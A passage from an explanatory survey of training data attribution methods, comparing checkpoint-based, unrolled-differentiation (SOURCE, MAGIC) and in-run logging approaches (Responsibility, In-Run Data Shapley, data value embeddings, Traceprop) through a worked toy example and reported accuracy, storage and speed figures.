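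Each additional checkpoint requires another gradient for every training example, so the choice of checkpoints largely determines how much computation is needed. Garima and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, and more often when it falls fast. They advise against saving them at the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates, or after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. On handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of the run agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint did.

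Checkpoints also differ in which training examples they rank highly. On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled pictures ranked highly at the 30th checkpoint included many deer and frogs, while those at the 150th included more trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. If a network learned to tell cats from dogs early on, a late checkpoint could miss the pictures that helped it do so.

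In practice people keep only a few checkpoints. Garima and colleagues used three for ImageNet. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) also uses three, chosen where the loss on held-out data drops substantially, and computes gradients for the last layer only. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) compared between 1 and 20 checkpoints in a related gradient method and found no consistent effect on accuracy. For example, with a tenth of CIFAR-100 selected for training, a ResNet-18 reached 28.79 per cent accuracy whether the selection used 1 checkpoint or 20. But that experiment selected thousands of pictures to train on, and errors in individual scores can cancel out across so many. Those errors matter more in a list of five pictures for one query.

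A missing record of the learning rate is not much of an obstacle. Weighting all the checkpoints equally gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

### Dividing the run into segments

To estimate what removing a training example would do, a method has to follow the effect of a step through all the later steps. In a direction where the loss has curvature σ, a step with learning rate η multiplies a small earlier shift in the weights by 1 − ησ. In the one-number model, σ is 1 and η is 0.1, so each later step shrinks the shift to 0.9 of its size.

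Doing this exactly requires the curvature at every step. SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation), from Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoids that by dividing the run into a few segments. It treats the average curvature and each example's average gradient as constant within a segment, and estimates them from the checkpoints saved there. For a segment of K steps, two formulas then replace the step-by-step calculation:

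share of an earlier shift that survives the segment = exp(−ηKσ)

shift in the weights from removing example i within the segment = (gᵢ / n) × (1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

Here n is the number of training examples. SOURCE applies the formulas separately in each direction of curvature. It carries the shift from each segment through the later segments, adds up the results and multiplies the total by the query's gradient.

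The second formula connects influence functions with TracIn. Where the curvature is high or the segment is long, it approaches gᵢ/(nσ), which is the influence function. Where the curvature is low, it approaches ηKgᵢ/n, a gradient multiplied by the amount of training, much as in TracIn. In between, it behaves roughly like an influence function with damping of 1/(ηK). Users normally choose the damping by trial and error, but here the amount of training determines it.

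The three-step run can serve as a single segment, with the three saved values of θ as its checkpoints. SOURCE doesn't use the exact order of the data, so a fair test compares its estimate with the effect of skipping a value, averaged over all six orders.

| Value | Influence function | SOURCE | Average effect of skipping the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 2.42 | 2.73 |
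| 9 | 21.7 | 6.13 | 7.09 |

The influence function overestimates the effect of the 9 threefold. SOURCE's estimate is within 14 per cent of the actual effect for each value, because its formula includes the number of steps.

In experiments on tables, images and text, SOURCE used six checkpoints in three segments. With only one training run per method, it had a higher LDS than hidden-state similarity, TracIn, TRAK and influence functions. When the researchers averaged over ten runs, it still had the highest LDS except on CIFAR-10. The largest network was GPT-2 small, so the experiments don't show how well SOURCE works on models of the size people usually want explained.

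SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. When training on partly corrupted data stopped after only three epochs, SOURCE did best, followed by TracIn and then influence functions. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks first on one dataset and then on another, for example digits rotated by different angles, and asked how the first dataset affected the final network. Influence functions can only pool the two datasets, as if the network had learned them together. SOURCE scores the first stage separately and then estimates how much of its effect the second stage erased.

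SOURCE would suit a language model that was pretrained and then fine-tuned. A release with a checkpoint from the end of each stage, such as Instella-MoE, comes close to the minimum SOURCE needs if the developers also give the learning rates and the number of steps. The analysis could still take too much computation. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much as EK-FAC influence functions, which are already slow. A faster version averages the weights within each segment first, and with three segments it takes three times as much computation as EK-FAC.

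SOURCE averages over data orders, so it comes closer to answering the average-model question. It may estimate the dark dog picture's usual effect in this kind of training but miss its effect in the particular run that produced the mistake.

### Storing the weights at every step

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) carried out the calculation without averaging in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, five years before SOURCE. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step training described earlier. Their method, SGD-influence, saves the weights, the learning rate and the list of examples at every step. After training, it goes through the steps in reverse, adding up each example's effect on the query and correcting for curvature. It doesn't need to store a Hessian, because software can compute the product of a Hessian and a list of numbers directly.

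To check the SGD-influence estimates, Hara and colleagues left each of 200 training examples out of an otherwise identical run and measured the change in average loss on held-out data. For small neural networks, the rank correlation between the estimated and measured changes (Kendall's tau, which tends to give lower values than Spearman's) was 0.75 on census records, 0.45 on newsgroup posts and 0.45 on handwritten digits. Influence functions scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 on the same data. For logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum, SGD-influence scored at least 0.93 on all three datasets.

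Saving the weights at every step takes a lot of storage. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira, 2021) reports 38.64 gigabytes of saved weights for a digit classifier trained for 20 epochs of 1,563 steps each, though one copy of its weights takes up only 1.236 megabytes. For GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights of four bytes each, 100,000 steps would produce about 50 terabytes, and saving the optimizer's state would add more.

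Hara and colleagues suggested going back through only the last epoch, which cuts the digit classifier's storage to 1.932 gigabytes. Suzuki and colleagues kept only the final weights and used them in place of the weights saved at each step. This needs 1.236 megabytes, 1,563 times less than the last-epoch version. When they deleted the training pictures that scored as most harmful and retrained, accuracy improved about as much as with Hara and colleagues' last-epoch version. Deleting random pictures brought no significant improvement.

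This result is encouraging for data cleaning, but the researchers did not compare the scores themselves with real removals. In the three-step run, SGD-influence with all the stored weights gives 1.39, 2.93 and 7.22 for the values 2, 4 and 9. Using the final weight throughout gives 0.40, 1.99 and 6.50. The earliest example's score falls most because θ changed most after its step. In the last epoch of a long run, the weights barely move, so using the final weights throughout that epoch probably introduces little error. For the same reason, scores from that epoch can reveal little about how the network first came to confuse dark cats with dogs.

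HyDRA, a 2021 method, makes a different simplification by treating the curvature as zero, so no later step shrinks an earlier shift. Bae and colleagues included HyDRA in a comparison for SOURCE and found that an accurate curvature estimate matters for good scores.

### MAGIC

According to the same 2024 paper, the largest network anyone had used the exact calculation on had 300,000 weights. A year later, Ilyas and Engstrom introduced MAGIC and tested it on a language model with 2 billion weights. For plain gradient descent, MAGIC computes the same derivative as SGD-influence. It also handles optimizers such as Adam, whose running averages carry an example's effect from one step to the next, and it doesn't need a copy of the weights from every step.

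MAGIC gives every training example a weight in the loss, normally 1. It then computes how the query's loss would respond to a small change in each of these weights:

1. Train the model, with all randomness fixed, and save some of the training states along the way.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final state.
3. Load or rebuild the state just before the last step, together with the batch used in that step.
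4. Differentiate through that single step. This gives the effect of each batch member's weight on the query's loss, which the method adds to that example's score. It also gives the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the earlier state.
5. Go back one step and repeat, until the start of training.

The three-step run is short enough to follow by hand:

| Step, in reverse order | θ before the step | Gradient of the query loss after the step | Effect of the example's weight on θ | Product |
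|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.58 | −8.578 | 0.842 | −7.22 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −7.720 | 0.38 | −2.93 |
| 2 | 0 | −6.948 | 0.2 | −1.39 |

The gradient shrinks by the factor of 0.9 from one row to the next. The products are negative because more weight on any of these values would lower the loss. MAGIC therefore predicts that dropping the 2, the 4 or the 9 would raise the loss by 1.39, 2.93 or 7.22, respectively. Rerunning the training without each value in turn gives increases of 1.40, 2.99 and 7.58. The predictions are slightly off because MAGIC calculates the effect of a tiny change in weight and assumes that the effect grows linearly up to full removal. The error grows with the size of the change. Dropping all three values at once raises the loss by 13.21, while MAGIC predicts 11.55.

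Steps 3 to 5 need the training states in reverse order, and a long run has too many to keep. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm, REPLAY, that solves this problem. If training is deterministic, REPLAY can rebuild a missing state by training forward again from an earlier one. It divides the run into segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment in the same way, and repeats this until the pieces are short enough to hold in memory. After working backward through a piece, it deletes those states and rebuilds the piece before it.

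For a run of T steps, this takes T + T log T training steps, while the number of stored states grows only with log T. The base of the logarithm is the number of segments at each division, chosen by the user. If a run of 1,024 steps is divided in two each time, the method takes as many steps as 11 full trainings and stores about 20 states. With 32 segments each time, it takes as many steps as 3 trainings but stores about 64 states. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to the choice of training data for robots, relies on rebuilding states this way to keep memory use practical.

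The records MAGIC needs can be quite small. Someone with the starting weights, data order, random seeds and original software could rebuild every state of the training run without intermediate checkpoints. But the rebuilt run has to match the original, including any random image cropping or flipping. If the data order is lost, TracIn and SOURCE can still use saved checkpoints, but a replay would produce a different network, and MAGIC would explain that network instead of the original.

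### Why the training procedure has to be smooth

Exact derivatives are not always useful. Suppose that giving one training picture 1 per cent more weight lowers the query's loss, 2 per cent more raises it, and 3 per cent more lowers it again. The derivative at the original weight may be correct, but it is almost no help in predicting what happens when the picture is removed from the training set.

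Ordinary training is often not smooth. Engstrom and colleagues found that REPLAY often gave infinite values on standard training procedures, and that its results were generally unhelpful. They therefore devised a test of smoothness that requires training only three times: on the original data, with a small change to the data, and with twice that change. The procedure is smooth if the first and second halves of the doubled change move most of the weights in the same direction.

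For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, batch size and network width affected smoothness. Scaling down the network's final output and placing batch normalization (which rescales the activations within each batch) before each layer's nonlinear function were also important. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones, though the most accurate versions were not always smooth. For language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimizer, because the derivatives can otherwise become extremely large.

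All of these changes affect training, so the developer has to make them before the run. Applying them to a finished classifier means training a new one, which may not misread the cat. As a workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest treating the weights after the first few hundred steps as the starting point. In their experience this is enough to make training smooth, but the scores then leave out everything the network learned in those first steps.

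### How accurate MAGIC is

Ilyas and Engstrom used MAGIC to reach an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 with a random 1 per cent of the data dropped, against 0.25 for earlier methods. In the same test on Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned on about 300,000 instructions and answers, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss correctly. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that the researchers had to rescale them to show them on the same graph.

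Part of this gap arises because TRAK estimates effects on the average model, while this test holds the training run fixed. The fixed run is still the right test for the owner of the misread cat, and no other method in this section has come close to MAGIC on it.

LDS scores get worse as more data is removed, because the straight line fits less well. In a later CIFAR-10 experiment in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), MAGIC's LDS fell from 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed to 0.78 with 5 per cent. For a fine-tuned language model with 92 million weights, it stayed above 0.99 with no decline. An explanation usually points to a handful of examples, far less than 1 per cent of the data. However, all these tests removed data at random. Removing the 50 pictures with the highest scores is a more extreme change than removing 50 random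 ones, so these tests can't show how well the straight line fits in that case.

Long runs bring another difficulty. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) used the Bergson library's version of MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million weights as they learned arithmetic. For short windows of the training run, MAGIC's LDS was between 0.57 and 0.99 on the subsets where the researchers also tried plain gradient products, which scored between −0.08 and 0.21. Over the full run, the gradient that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with every step, a rate that would multiply it by more than 10¹⁷ over 10,000 steps. More time and computing power may therefore not be enough to explain something a model learned early in a long pretraining run. So far, the evidence for MAGIC comes from short training runs, fine-tuning and short windows of longer runs.

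Ilyas and Engstrom put the compute for each MAGIC query at three to five training runs. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, that is about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long for a single query, but most of that time goes to preparation that can be reused for later queries, while MAGIC has to go back through the run for each one. By these figures, MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. For a large model, even one query usually requires too much compute, unless it covers only a short fine-tuning stage.

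### Spreading the price over many queries

Chen and colleagues found a way to share replays among queries. The backward pass starts from one query's gradient, and every later operation is linear. If it starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients, it therefore returns the same weighted sum of their scores. In the one-number model, a single replay is enough for any number of queries, because their gradients are all for the same weight and differ only by a scale factor. A query with a true value of 3 has a final gradient 0.184 times that of the query with a value of 10, so all its scores are also 0.184 times as large.

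In a real network, different queries have different lists of scores, and a few mixes can only approximate them. The method works in rounds:

1. Choose a mix of the queries and run one replay, which returns a list with one mixed score per training example.
2. Run one pass forward through training to find how the final weights respond if the examples' weights change in proportion to that list.
3. Multiply this response by each query's own gradient. The result is the overlap between the query's unknown list of scores and the mixed list.
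4. Use the overlaps to improve the estimates for all the queries at once, then choose the next mix.

Chen and colleagues credit the idea of the forward pass to *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026). That paper has the more ambitious aim of storing a compact summary of a training run that predicts the effect of deleting any small set of examples. Its summary includes higher-order terms, so it can in principle capture some of the curvature that MAGIC leaves out.

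The two versions of the method, MAGE and SPELL, choose the mixes differently. MAGE picks the mixes that account for most of the variation in the queries' gradients, so queries with large scores dominate. SPELL rescales the queries after each round so that they all count about equally. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries with 1 per cent of the training data removed. The classifier is a ResNet-9, and the language model is the one with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on short children's stories.

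| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 replays | CIFAR-10, 100 replays | Stories, 50 replays | Stories, 100 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query per replay | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Random mixes | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

MAGIC, with 500 separate replays, has an LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on the stories. SPELL therefore reaches a bit more than a third of MAGIC's LDS with a tenth of the replays, and about half with a fifth. MAGE does no better than random mixes on the LDS, but it recovers the scores themselves best. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, its overall error was 16 per cent, against 78 per cent for SPELL. That error depends mostly on the queries with the largest scores, while the LDS weights every query equally.

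If each replay takes as much compute as three to five trainings, 50 replays still take as much as 150 to 250 trainings, not counting the forward passes. Chen and colleagues compare SPELL only with other ways of using the same replays, not with TRAK or EK-FAC. An LDS of 0.34 isn't far above the 0.25 that Ilyas and Engstrom report for earlier methods on a similar classifier, so it is unclear whether someone with 500 queries should use replays at all.

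The top row of the table also averages over queries with very different accuracy. The 50 queries with a replay of their own get MAGIC's exact scores, and if those are as accurate as usual, the other 450 on CIFAR-10 average only about 0.15. For someone trying to explain a single misclassified cat image, mixing queries would only make the answer less accurate, and one replay of the original run would be a better use of the compute needed for three to five trainings.

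## Recording each example's effect while the model trains

MAGIC has to go back through the training run for every new query. A developer who knows in advance that someone will want explanations can instead log each example's effect on the network during training, then search the log when a query arrives. Which queries the developer can answer this way depends on what the log contains.

### The Responsibility table

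Khadivpour and colleagues call their method Responsibility. It uses a table with a row for each weight and a column for each training example:

1. Set every entry to zero before training.
2. After each training step, measure how far each weight moved, ignoring the direction.
3. Add that distance to the weight's entry for the example used in the step.
4. When training ends, find the example with the largest entry in each row.

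To explain an output, the user runs the query through the network, finds the most activated weight (the one that passes on the largest signal for this input), and looks up the example that changed that weight most during training. The search can cover the whole network, one layer, or only the weights that feed the neuron for a particular class. Khadivpour and colleagues leave that choice to the developer, although it can change which example is selected.

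The method therefore connects a query to a training example through a single weight, although an output usually depends on many. For this reason, the paper suggests looking at several highly activated weights. A weight may also pass on a large signal because it was already large before training, in which case no training example contributed much to that signal.

In the three-step run, the entries for 2, 4 and 9 are 0.2, 0.38 and 0.842. The model has only one weight, so Responsibility returns the 9 for every query. If the query's true value is 10, the 9 helped, since skipping it raises the loss by 7.58. If the true value is 0, the step on the 9 raised the loss from 0.17 to 1.01. The user sees the same example in both cases and can't tell whether it helped or hurt.

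Khadivpour and colleagues have also tried separate tables for increases and decreases. That would not help here, because all three values raise θ. Whether raising θ is good or bad depends on the query, so the query's gradient is needed too. If the table kept the signs of its entries, a user could multiply them by the query's gradient at the end of training and add up the products over all the weights. For the query of 10, this estimates that skipping the 2, 4 or 9 would raise the loss by 1.72, 3.26 or 7.22, not far from the true 1.40, 2.99 and 7.58. For the query of 0, the estimates correctly turn negative. A signed table would hold most of what a rough influence estimate needs, but Responsibility drops the signs and never uses the query's gradient.

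Unsigned distances also keep accumulating after a model stops making progress. Once the one-number model has settled into its cycle, each further epoch adds 0.32 to the 2's entry, 0.09 to the 4's and 0.42 to the 9's. In a long training run, the largest entries will increasingly belong to examples that the network never fits, such as outliers and mislabelled pictures.

### How big the table gets

The table has as many entries as there are weights times examples. For a network with a million weights and 30,000 training pictures, at four bytes per entry, it takes

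1,000,000 × 30,000 × 4 bytes = 120 gigabytes

Logging only a last layer of 20,000 weights reduces this to 2.4 gigabytes. LeNet-5, the small digit classifier in the paper's appendix, has 61,706 weights, and a full table for the 60,000 training digits in MNIST would take about 15 gigabytes. VGG-16, the photograph classifier that misread the dark cat, has well over 100 million weights, so a full table for 10,000 pictures would take more than 4 terabytes. For a network of that size, a developer has to choose which weights to log before knowing which outputs will need explaining.

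The developer needs the full table only during training. Afterwards, they can keep only the number of the top-ranked example for each weight, which takes 4 megabytes for a million weights. But this discards the second- and third-ranked examples, and an explanation with only one example is easy to misread.

### Training on one example at a time

If a step uses several examples, the table records the full change in every weight for each of them. For example, if the one-number model starts at θ = 0 and takes a step on a batch of all three values, the average gradient is −5, so θ moves to 0.5, and the 2, 4 and 9 all get an entry of 0.5. Opposite gradients can also cancel. At θ = 3, a batch of 2 and 4 would leave the weight unchanged, and both values would get an entry of 0, although each has a nonzero gradient. Reshuffling the batches between epochs groups each example with different ones, which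 averages out some of the other examples' influence on its entries but doesn't recover the gradients that cancelled.

Khadivpour and colleagues avoid the problem by training with a batch size of one. This is slow, because an epoch of 30,000 pictures takes 30,000 steps instead of 938 with batches of 32, and graphics processors work best on many examples at once. It also changes the training, so the network they explain may differ from the one a developer would otherwise have built. A batch size of one fully isolates each example's effect only with plain gradient descent, because Adam's running averages make earlier examples partly responsible for each step. Khadivpour and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the credit equally may not suit every optimizer.

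A developer can avoid these small batches by computing a separate gradient for each example. In plain gradient descent, the weight change is the sum of the examples' contributions. The newer methods below compute these contributions with almost no extra work.

### Was Responsibility the first?

Khadivpour and colleagues describe their method as, to their knowledge, the first example-based approach to derive explanations from what a network learned during a particular training run. If this means that it was the first to inspect the training process, it is wrong, because SGD-influence followed a single run step by step in 2019 and TracIn did much the same in 2020. The paper cites neither, though it does cite HyDRA, which also traces examples through training but which it groups with methods that establish something general about the training set. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training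 Data Influence* credits the 2019 work with defining what it means to remove an example from one particular run and with the usual way of approximating this, and lists HyDRA among the later methods that use the approximation.

The narrower claim that nobody had previously logged raw weight changes and connected them to a query through the query's most activated weight may be true. But that connection is the weakest part of the method. The earlier methods estimate either the effect of removing an example or the example's share of the fall in the loss, and a Responsibility entry estimates neither.

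### What the appendix shows

In the paper's main text, the researchers promise evidence that Responsibility does not usually reduce a model's accuracy, but the appendix contains no such test. The only support is a remark that a film-review classifier trained with batch size one performed as well as the earlier work it was modelled on. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached only 60 per cent accuracy, which they attribute to the reduced training set. Without a run with larger batches for comparison, it is hard to rule out the batch size as a cause. The logging itself only reads the weights, so it cannot affect accuracy.

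To study variation between runs, they trained LeNet-5 with three random seeds and displayed 40 training digits for each, chosen by four versions of the score. Some digits appear for all three seeds and others for only one. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the method captures differences in how each model was trained, because they compared the pictures by eye, and a method that chose digits at random would also return different ones each time. A better test would check whether the digits that appear for only one seed matter more to that network than to the other two.

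Another experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The classifier got 70 of 600 test pictures wrong. It misclassified seven pullovers as coats, and Responsibility returned the same training picture for six of them. All three shirts misclassified as pullovers also shared one training picture. The researchers see this as insight into where the model fails, but the method would tend to produce repeats anyway because it assigns only one training picture to each weight. All queries with the same most activated weight therefore get the same explanation. Representer points also produced repeats, but for a different reason.

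The results on label errors are more solid. The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the labels in a set of 1,000 pictures of T-shirts and shirts, then checked the pictures in order of their effect on the first layer. After 200 checks they had found 24 more wrong labels than in a random order. A random order would turn up about 20, so they had found roughly 44 of the 100 errors. On CIFAR-10, TracIn found more than 80 per cent of the errors in the first fifth of its ranking, though with a different network and far more data.

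The paper's main evidence comes from a user study and from a second network that predicts the first network's mistakes. Neither measures how the first network would behave if it had been trained without the returned example.

### Sharing out each step's progress

A developer who already has the query can measure or closely estimate its loss at every step, which is better than logging weight changes. The remaining problem is how to divide each change in the loss among the examples in a batch. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings. A player's share is the average amount that the player adds by joining, taken over all the orders in which the group could form. The shares always add up to the total, and players who contribute equally get equal shares.

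Earlier researchers applied the rule to training data by treating a whole training run as the game. This required retraining on many subsets, and the resulting scores describe the training procedure on average. Wang and colleagues instead treat each training step as a separate game, in which the players are the examples in the batch and the payoff is the fall in the query's loss. An example's final score is the sum of its shares over the run, so the scores apply to the particular model that the run produced.

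Checking every order would still take too long, but one training step changes the loss so little that a simple approximation works, and with it the average has an exact formula:

share of example i = η (g_q · gᵢ) − ½ η² (gᵢ · H_q G)

The left-hand term is TracIn's score, with the same symbols. Wang and colleagues point out that this gives TracIn a justification it previously lacked. In the other term, H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss and G is the sum of the gradients in the batch. This term lowers an example's share when the rest of the batch pushes the model in the same direction, so near-copies in a batch divide the credit between them.

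Starting from θ = 0 with η = 0.1, a step on a batch of all three values moves θ to 1.5 and reduces the loss for a query of 10 from 50 to 36.125.

| Value | First-order share | Correction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −0.15 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.30 | 3.70 |
| 9 | 9 | −0.675 | 8.325 |
| Total | 15 | −1.125 | 13.875 |

The corrected shares add up to the actual fall. In the original three-step run, with one value per batch, the formula gives each value's exact credit. On GPT-2 small, first-order estimates of the change in loss from a step were generally within 10 per cent of the true figure, and second-order estimates within 4 per cent.

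Like TracIn's scores, these shares take no account of what later steps undo or make up for.

### Getting the products without the gradients

Computing a separate gradient for each example normally rules out efficient batches. Wang and colleagues avoid this with what they call the ghost dot-product. Like EK-FAC, it relies on the fact that an example's gradient in a layer is the product of its incoming activations, a, and its error signal, b. For two examples, the dot product of their gradients is then

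(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

For the GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this replaces a dot product over 2.4 million numbers with two smaller ones, over 768 and 3,072 numbers. For text, the calculation covers every pair of token positions, so long passages take more work. Training already computes both lists. The researchers add the query to each batch, record its products with the other examples, and leave it out when they update the weights.

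On GPT-2 small, training with first-order scores ran at almost normal speed. Second-order scores, which need an extra backward pass, roughly doubled the training time. A direct implementation that computes a separate gradient for each example was more than 30 times slower than either.

The researchers then used the scores to clean the Pile, a large collection of text. About 16 per cent of the passages had negative second-order scores against held-out text. After they removed these passages and trained again, the model needed about 25 per cent fewer steps to reach the same loss. Filtering with influence functions instead helped slightly less. The retraining tests the scores of the removed passages as a group, not the score of each passage.

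The scores also changed during training. For a query about mathematics, passages from general web pages helped during the first few steps, briefly hurt, and then made almost no difference. A score computed from the final weights alone could not have shown the early help.

### Needing the query before training

In-Run Data Shapley computes its scores during training, so it needs the query before training starts. A developer with a fixed test set can provide that, but the owner of the misread cat can't use the method, because the network already existed when they brought it the photograph. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and computing approximate scores from those, which amounts to the checkpoint version of TracIn. The ghost dot-product therefore helps most with questions chosen in advance, but people usually ask for an explanation because an output surprised them.

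### Adjusting the scores for Adam

Wang and colleagues also scored the examples in their GPT-2 experiments as if they had trained with plain gradient descent, when they had used AdamW, a version of Adam. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so a large gradient does not necessarily produce a large step.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* by comparing the query's gradient with the update Adam would make for an example, instead of with the example's raw gradient. The shortcut through activations and error signals doesn't work with the square root in Adam's division, so they use a linear approximation around the previous step's value. The resulting scores correlated at 0.98 with those from the exact formula.

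GPT-2 small processed 87.85 passages a second when trained with these scores, compared with 92.41 in ordinary training, a slowdown of about 5 per cent. Memory use rose by less than a megabyte. Computing a separate Adam update for every example cut the speed to 25.58 passages a second and used two and a half times the memory.

It is less clear how much the correction matters. Ding and colleagues report that their corrected scores correlate above 0.99 with the actual effect of single Adam steps. For uncorrected scores, they report correlations of 0.11, 0.74 and 0.84 in different parts of the paper. The relevant figure is 0.84, which comes from a comparison within one Adam run. The 0.11 appears to come from comparing separate runs with the two optimizers, which would differ even if the scores were perfect. The 0.84 suggests that scores that assume plain gradient descent are less accurate for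 Adam but still useful.

In a further experiment, Ding and colleagues used queries that repeated part of a training passage and checked where that passage ranked among about 1,000. Its average rank was 3.4 with the correction and 166 without. But in Wang and colleagues' version of this test, which also used a model trained with AdamW, the uncorrected scores ranked the right passage first out of about 320,000. Ding and colleagues used a smaller model and much less text, so something other than the optimizer probably accounts for part of the difference between the results.

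Their formula also treats Adam's running averages as fixed at each step, so it leaves out how an example's gradient changes later steps through those averages. MAGIC includes this effect.

### Data value embedding

To answer queries that arrive after training, the log has to hold something that doesn't depend on the query. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* uses an estimate of how far the final weights would have moved if a particular step had left the example out. The paper calls this list of numbers the example's data value embedding. The work happens in two stages:

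1. During training, save a compressed gradient for each example in each batch.
2. After training, go through the saved gradients from the last step to the first and correct each one for the steps that followed it.

At the last step the embedding is simply the learning rate times the gradient. For an earlier use of example i, it is

eᵢ = η gᵢ − η × (sum of (gⱼ · gᵢ) eⱼ over all later uses j)

If later batches contain similar examples, their gradients overlap with gᵢ and the subtraction is large. An early passage on quantum computing therefore keeps its influence if it remains one of the few on the subject, but loses most of it if many more follow, since the model would have learned the subject from them anyway.

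For each query, the user computes the query's gradient on the finished model and takes its dot product with every embedding. In the three-step run, each embedding is a single number, computed for the table with the model's exact curvature. The table compares the predicted changes in loss with those from real reruns that skip one value.

| Value | Responsibility entry | Embedding | Query of 10, predicted | Query of 10, actual | Query of 0, predicted | Query of 0, actual |
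|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.162 | +1.39 | +1.40 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.38 | −0.342 | +2.93 | +2.99 | −0.49 | −0.43 |
| 9 | 0.842 | −0.842 | +7.22 | +7.58 | −1.20 | −0.84 |

The predictions for the query of 10 match MAGIC's. The three stored numbers also work for the query of 0 with no replay, and they correctly show that the 9 did the most harm.

In a real network, the predictions are less accurate than MAGIC's. The method estimates curvature from the gradients, which suits the loss used for language models and classifiers but not the squared error of the one-number model. It also compresses the gradients, treats each layer separately and, like the original In-Run Data Shapley, computes scores for Adam as if it were plain gradient descent.

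The paper tests its results directly on the single-model question by leaving out 100 handwritten digits one at a time and repeating the rest of the run exactly. For a small convolutional network, the rank correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.82 when the digit was missing only from the last epoch and 0.68 when it was missing throughout. On a plain two-layer network trained for ten epochs, influence functions showed almost no correlation with the real effects, while the embeddings still did well. These results are good, but the networks were all tiny, and the researchers skipped the compression for at least the plain network.

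For larger models, the paper mostly reports storage and speed. With Pythia-410M, an open language model, and 1 per cent of the Pile, the embeddings took 171 gigabytes, about as much as LoGRA's stored data. After training, the method processed 668 examples a second and LoGRA only 42, because LoGRA has to run the network again on all the training data. This comparison excludes saving gradients during training, which, according to the paper, should add almost no overhead if the disk writing happens in the background. At the same rate, one pass through the whole Pile would fill about 17 terabytes, and every additional epoch would add as much again, because the method stores a new embedding each time an example is used.

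The embeddings also show when examples matter. In the Pythia run, examples from a short period at the start had a large influence on the final model. Influence then dropped for a long stretch and rose gradually towards the end. A developer who can't log the whole run might therefore leave out the middle first. But the correction needs the gradients of later steps, so a gap in the log would make the scores for the early examples too high.

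In one example with GPT-2, the query was an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game. After the first epoch, a different passage, about the history of war, ranked first. The matching passage ranked first only after the second and third epochs. The paper's explanation is that the model first trained on the matching passage during the low stretch, so later training had largely replaced its effect.

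### Traceprop

Saving gradients during training is useful only if it doesn't slow the training much. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, measured the slowdown and also moved the curvature estimate into the training run. Ordinary influence tools go through the training data once more after training to recompute the gradients, and some go through it again to estimate curvature. Both passes repeat work that training has already done and thrown away. Traceprop keeps it:

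1. Small pieces of code attached to each layer catch the incoming activations and the error signals for every example in the batch.
2. Random tables shrink both lists, and the product of the short lists serves as the compressed gradient.
3. The same short lists update two small tables per layer, which record how the activations and the error signals vary. These play the role of EK-FAC's tables, in compressed form.
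4. When a query arrives, the software uses the tables to correct the stored gradients for curvature and compares them with the query's gradient.

Shrinking each list to eight numbers reduces a layer's gradient to 64 numbers. The main experiment logged 34 layers, so each example takes 2,176 numbers, or about 9 kilobytes. Batches can be any size because the error signals for different examples stay separate until the final sum.

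Nautival advises against this kind of logging for networks that use batch normalization, including many image classifiers. Batch normalization makes each example's output depend on the other examples in its batch, so an example no longer has a gradient of its own.

The main comparison is with LogIX, the software that implements LoGRA. By default, LogIX makes a separate pass to measure how the full-size activations and error signals vary, then bases its compression on those measurements. It can also compress at random, which takes only one pass and allows logging during training. The overheads below are the extra time relative to plain training. The LDS comes from a separate experiment on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

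| Method | Passes | Overhead, Pythia-1B | Overhead, Pythia-6.9B | LDS, small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceprop | 1 | 2.6% | 11.3% | 0.641 |
| LogIX, random compression | 1 | 10.7% | 27.0% | 0.639 |
| LogIX, default | 2 | 147.9% | Not measured | 0.629 |

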